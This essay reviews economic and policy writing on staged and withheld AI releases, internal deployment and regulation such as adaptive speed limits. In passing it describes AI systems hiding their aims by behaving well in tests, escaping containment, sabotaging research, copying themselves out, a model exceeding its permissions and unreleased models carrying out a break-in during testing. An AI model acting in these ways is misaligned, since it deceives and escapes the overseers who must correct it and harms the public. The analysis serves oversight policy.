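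A faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption. Faster improvement raises the possible damage as well as the benefit, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. In one example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, the average wait for a disaster that is coming is 20 years, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. By the formula, about 78% of sectors should be using the slower-growing technology after 40 years, but only about 30% should be using the faster one.

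These periods are not a timetable for releasing AI models. In the illustration, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so nothing is lost at first by waiting, whereas current AI models are already useful to many people. The result about faster growth also depends on the damage being larger than the output. When damage is small, faster growth should speed up adoption. The paper adds that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or something else prevents misuse, which is what safeguards are supposed to do.

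Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger over time, no matter how few of them use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harm shows up only through use, so rapid adoption has the advantage of exposing problems early.

A small example in the style of his model has two periods. Full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 3. If it is harmful, full use in the first period is certain to reveal the harm, and two-thirds use has a two-thirds chance of revealing it. The table gives the average total result without discounting.

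| Use in the first period | If people can stop later | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Two-thirds | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If people can abandon the technology should it prove harmful, they should adopt it fully at once. If they cannot, a partial start is better because it limits the harm they would be stuck with. Waiting is the worst choice in both cases, since they learn nothing by waiting.

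The distinction applies fairly well to AI release. Hosted models fit Gans's reversible case, which favours releasing them quickly and watching them closely, while published weights fit the irreversible one. But if a hosted model causes severe enough harm, the consequences can be irreversible even if the company withdraws it. For example, switching off a model that helped someone steal a hospital's records doesn't recover the records.

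*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) comes closest to modelling staged release. In its model, a developer can release its system to everyone immediately, or first test it on a limited group and then decide whether to release or withdraw it. Each additional tester provides less information than the one before. If uncertainty about harm is low, the best policy is full release without a test. If it is high, a regulator should limit the size of the test, then approve the system or order its withdrawal based on the results.

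If developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and bear only part of the harm, then without regulation they will test on too many people and release too readily. A tax equal to the damage would not fix this, because an optimistic developer expects to pay very little. The regulator also can't observe how optimistic each developer is, so it can't adjust the tax to match. A direct limit on the number of users avoids both problems. If nobody could reverse the release, testing on a limited number of users would have no value, and the regulator would have to decide once, on the evidence it had.

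Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as an example of their limited test, but it fits only partly. Anthropic already thought it knew the main danger, and gave the AI model to selected organisations mostly so that they could repair their software. The choice of users was therefore central to Glasswing, whereas the economists' model treats all users as alike, so it doesn't matter who takes part in the test. Their model supports releasing in stages but offers little guidance on dividing access among different groups. Acemoglu and Lensman's work is more useful for that, because it shows that a regulator can improve on free adoption by barring a technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. A developer that blocks exploit-writing but allows bookkeeping is making a similar distinction between uses.

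*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from the passage of time. In its model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator or care less about the harm. The paper recommends an adaptive speed limit, under which the regulator caps how far the firm may have scaled up by each date and changes the cap as new information arrives. The firm can go more slowly without penalty.

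In the paper's model, this rule provably gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm privately knows and however it weighs gains against harms. It is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon partway through. The regulator still has to estimate the danger well enough to set the cap.

The "level" of the technology in their model can stand for how widely a firm has deployed it or how far the firm has developed it. For a hosted model, the cap could be a number of customers. That would not work for open weights, because publication makes them available to everyone at once, so a speed limit would have to apply to the capability of published models.

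## What it costs to keep a model from the public

A speed limit like the one Koh and Sanguanmoo propose can restrict how widely a company deploys a model or how far it develops one. Most of the 2026 restrictions were on deployment, limiting customers' access while the company's own staff kept using the model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, argues that this may make the worst outcomes more likely. The project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research.

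### How a delay could backfire

The post is about two disasters: an AI system that takes power for goals no human holds, and a small group of people who use AI to take power for themselves. It describes the route to either as a cycle.

1. A company trains a model and uses it in-house for AI research. The public can't use it.
2. The model helps to build a stronger successor.
3. The company releases the successor. If the successor is able and inclined to take over, it does. Otherwise the company puts it to work on research, and the cycle starts again.

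The disaster happens in step 3, but the author thinks guarding the release at that point is too late, because the model that did the research has already determined its successor's goals. By then the company might be unable to keep the successor inside. It could hide its aims by behaving well in tests, outmanoeuvre the people trying to contain it, or escape. It could also be so useful that competition pushes the company to sell it.

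Delaying a public release gives governments and outside researchers less time to understand what is coming, deprives them of AI help with safety research, and leaves more power with the company. The author therefore recommends not delaying a public release unless development and internal use slow down too. In a footnote, the author also suggests that once models can nearly automate AI research, companies should release each one before using it for that work.

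The author argues tentatively and concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, though its effect over one to five years is unclear. Release also lets rivals use the model for their own research or train cheaper models on its answers, which the author calls plausibly the biggest downside. To limit this, the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research, as Claude Fable 5 does. But this weakens the argument about power, because the developer would then be the only company using the model for the work that matters most to its lead.

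How much of this applies today depends on how much research the models do. METR concluded in November that AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but that human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants. So step 2 has partly happened, while a model that sets its successor's goals is still a forecast. The author's view that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training is harder to accept. The model may well have posed little risk of a global catastrophe, but it could write working exploits for flaws that almost nobody had patched, and criminals could use them to do a lot of damage short of a catastrophe.

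### How far ahead the internal models are

According to dates Anthropic has published, the public got access to one class of models 105 days after the company's staff did. Staff got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the first outside partners got the model 42 days later, on 7 April. The public got Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June, then lost access until 1 July because of the government's order.

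That is not long by past standards, since OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training in August 2022. But current models can speed up research while they are held back, whereas GPT-4 could do little of this.

The dates are less precise for Anthropic's later models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified three recent unreleased models, the first of which finished training in July, at least 97 days before METR published its findings on 5 November. Outsiders know the three only by codenames, so they can't easily tell whether one of them became Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

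Measuring the gap in days also understates it when progress speeds up. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier pace since October 2025. At that pace, 105 days bring as much progress as 200 days used to.

Anthropic staff with access to the company's best internal model told METR that the model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. This evidence is weak because it comes from informal polls and interviews. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

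People who see only the released models can miss the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, points out that the public models are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The faster trend is clear only when the internal models are included. This is good evidence for the post's claim that a gap between internal and public models leaves society badly informed.

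The gap may soon be much wider. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had far more powerful models than they had released, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. The sources are anonymous, but there is public evidence of strong unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Some insiders want the companies to keep future frontier models in-house permanently.

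Commercial incentives could also keep models from the public. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, notes that a public release requires filters, legal work and training for tasks such as making slides, none of which helps a company build its next model. Patel expects the leading company to decide eventually that public release isn't worth the effort.

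### Danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing a powerful AI model before sale is not enough, because a company can endanger the public without selling anything. Such testing makes sense for products like cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. With powerful AI, thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, or the model itself may sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. The risk of theft begins once the model exists, even if nobody uses it.

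The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 supports part of this. Unreleased OpenAI models carried it out during testing, so no limit on customers could have prevented it. The evidence on theft is less direct. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many may have been trivial, and the number doesn't show that anyone exploited them, but it suggests that a determined thief had weaknesses to try.

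METR recommended that companies forecast what their models will be able to do, test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, monitor that use, and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI now requires a safety review before employees can use a new model. METR also recommended that companies disclose dangerous abilities in unreleased models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes reporting on four subjects: what internal models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply, and who is in charge. These reports could intensify competition by showing rivals what is possible, but according to the paper, this risk is small if regulators see the details and the public gets a summary.

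Companies that keep a model secret also lose a source of correction, because outsiders can't complain about a model they don't know exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that companies often fix problems once the public notices them. Within 48 hours of a backlash, for example, Anthropic dropped its plan to secretly weaken Fable's answers. The paper also finds that laws can miss internal systems because the line between exempt research and regulated deployment is vague.

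Outside researchers can fill part of the gap, on terms the companies set. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' written reasoning. The companies decided which private evidence METR could publish but had no control over its conclusions. Omissions from a company's own public reports can also matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below twofold, while the private version added that it was "plausible" the company had exceeded that.

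### Can companies stage internal use too?

Before giving Mythos Preview to staff widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking its alignment, the first time it had done this for a model. The check missed the most worrying behaviour. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the security think tank IST, notes that this behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use, because long tasks on a live network were hard to simulate. A company can therefore learn things from internal use, as from a public release, that it can't learn from a check beforehand. This favours starting with a few staff on low-stakes work and widening access slowly.

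The more ambitious idea is to keep a new model away from AI research for a while. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days, and Amodei recommended a legal minimum of 60 to 90. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, estimates the effects:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
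|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians from a forecasting model, with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait applies to every improved model. By the same method, Anthropic's six-week delay in starting to train its next model pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The wait causes a longer delay because it recurs with each model.

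The 14-day rule is also hard to check. Work on alignment and security is exempt, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes remedies for such problems, including outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Amodei also wants companies to assess risks before training or internally deploying a frontier model, and the government to be able to block either step.

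Patel would add to the waiting period a requirement that the public have the model for at least 90 days before the company uses it to build a successor. Customers would then come before the company's own researchers, the reverse of the usual order. Patel argues that a model too unreliable for the public is far too unreliable to build the next one, and that the problems a company must solve for release are a subset of those it must solve for research.

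The first claim holds for some faults but not others. GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions, which would be at least as dangerous in a research lab as in a bank. But a model that strangers can trick into helping with a bioweapon might be safe with 50 vetted scientists who have no wish to trick it, and unsafe with a million customers. So release can create problems that research does not. Patel allows companies time to build filters first, so the rule would still work, but it could delay research on a well-behaved model because of a danger that exists only outside the company.

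### Partners, public understanding and support for a slowdown

According to the AI Futures post, limited releases miss most of the benefits of public ones, and giving only selected outsiders access to a model probably won't show people what it can do.

The public learned a lot about Mythos Preview from a few testers. Anthropic published a full system card for the model even though it wasn't selling it, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported its own tests. METR tried an early version in March and, according to The Decoder, estimated that it had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. But the estimate ranged from 8.5 to 55 hours because the model was too capable for METR's tests to measure precisely. Lawyers and teachers can tell very little from such a wide range about how well the model would do their own work, which they learn by using it.

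A delay might also help indirectly, by getting people used to the idea of slowing down. The post accepts this as a possible justification, provided that those who rely on it say so. So far there is little evidence that delays have this effect. Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, summarises the two developments behind Amodei's change of mind as AI that helps to build AI and the Hugging Face break-in. Both took place inside companies, and neither involved a withheld release. The government's response to Mythos-class models, the order of 2 June, mainly concerned access before release and did not slow development. Anthropic has since held back both releases and training, but that doesn't show that holding back releases led it to hold back training.

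### Who gains from a lead

Early access gives an advantage, which matters most if it lasts. In software security it hasn't lasted long, since other developers' models came close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability within months. The European banks that Glasswing left out were behind only for months.

AI research could be different, because an advantage there can compound. Suppose one of two evenly matched companies trains a model that doubles its research speed. If the other gets an equally good model four months later, the first will have done eight months' worth of research in that time, and its rival four. The first company keeps that lead once both work at the same speed, and the lead grows if it has used the time to build a model that doubles its speed again. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident in that judgement.

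Governments could gain too. The June order gives US officials an early look at powerful hacking models, with a central role for the NSA. The spy agency could therefore learn of software flaws before the people who need to fix them.

Releasing every model would only partly narrow these leads, because the developer would still know its models best and have the most computing power to run them. Rules on internal research use address the compounding directly, regardless of which models the public can buy.

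### Is "too dangerous to release" a sales pitch?

Sceptics have asked since GPT-2 whether withholding a model costs its developer anything, and the question became more pressing when Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later the company announced release delays, and its shares rose. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported the rise in its headline.

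Tech Trenches argues for suspicion about the training delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, so nobody outside can confirm that it moved. Anthropic disclosed the delay of more than a month to investors in October as a business risk, then presented it in November as leadership on safety. It also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing.

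Tech Trenches admits that the share price proves little, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. It also accepts that some delay was real, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Holding back a model also costs money. According to a comment quoted by Willison (2026), developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months of wide availability, before competitors catch up. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its lead by keeping Mythos back from February to June.

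Outside tests are better evidence than either side's account of motives. The AI Security Institute's results and Mozilla's repairs show that Anthropic did not invent the danger of Mythos Preview, even if it welcomed the publicity. OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its permissions, which would be poor publicity. Suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss when nobody outside can observe the delay, such as a later start to training.
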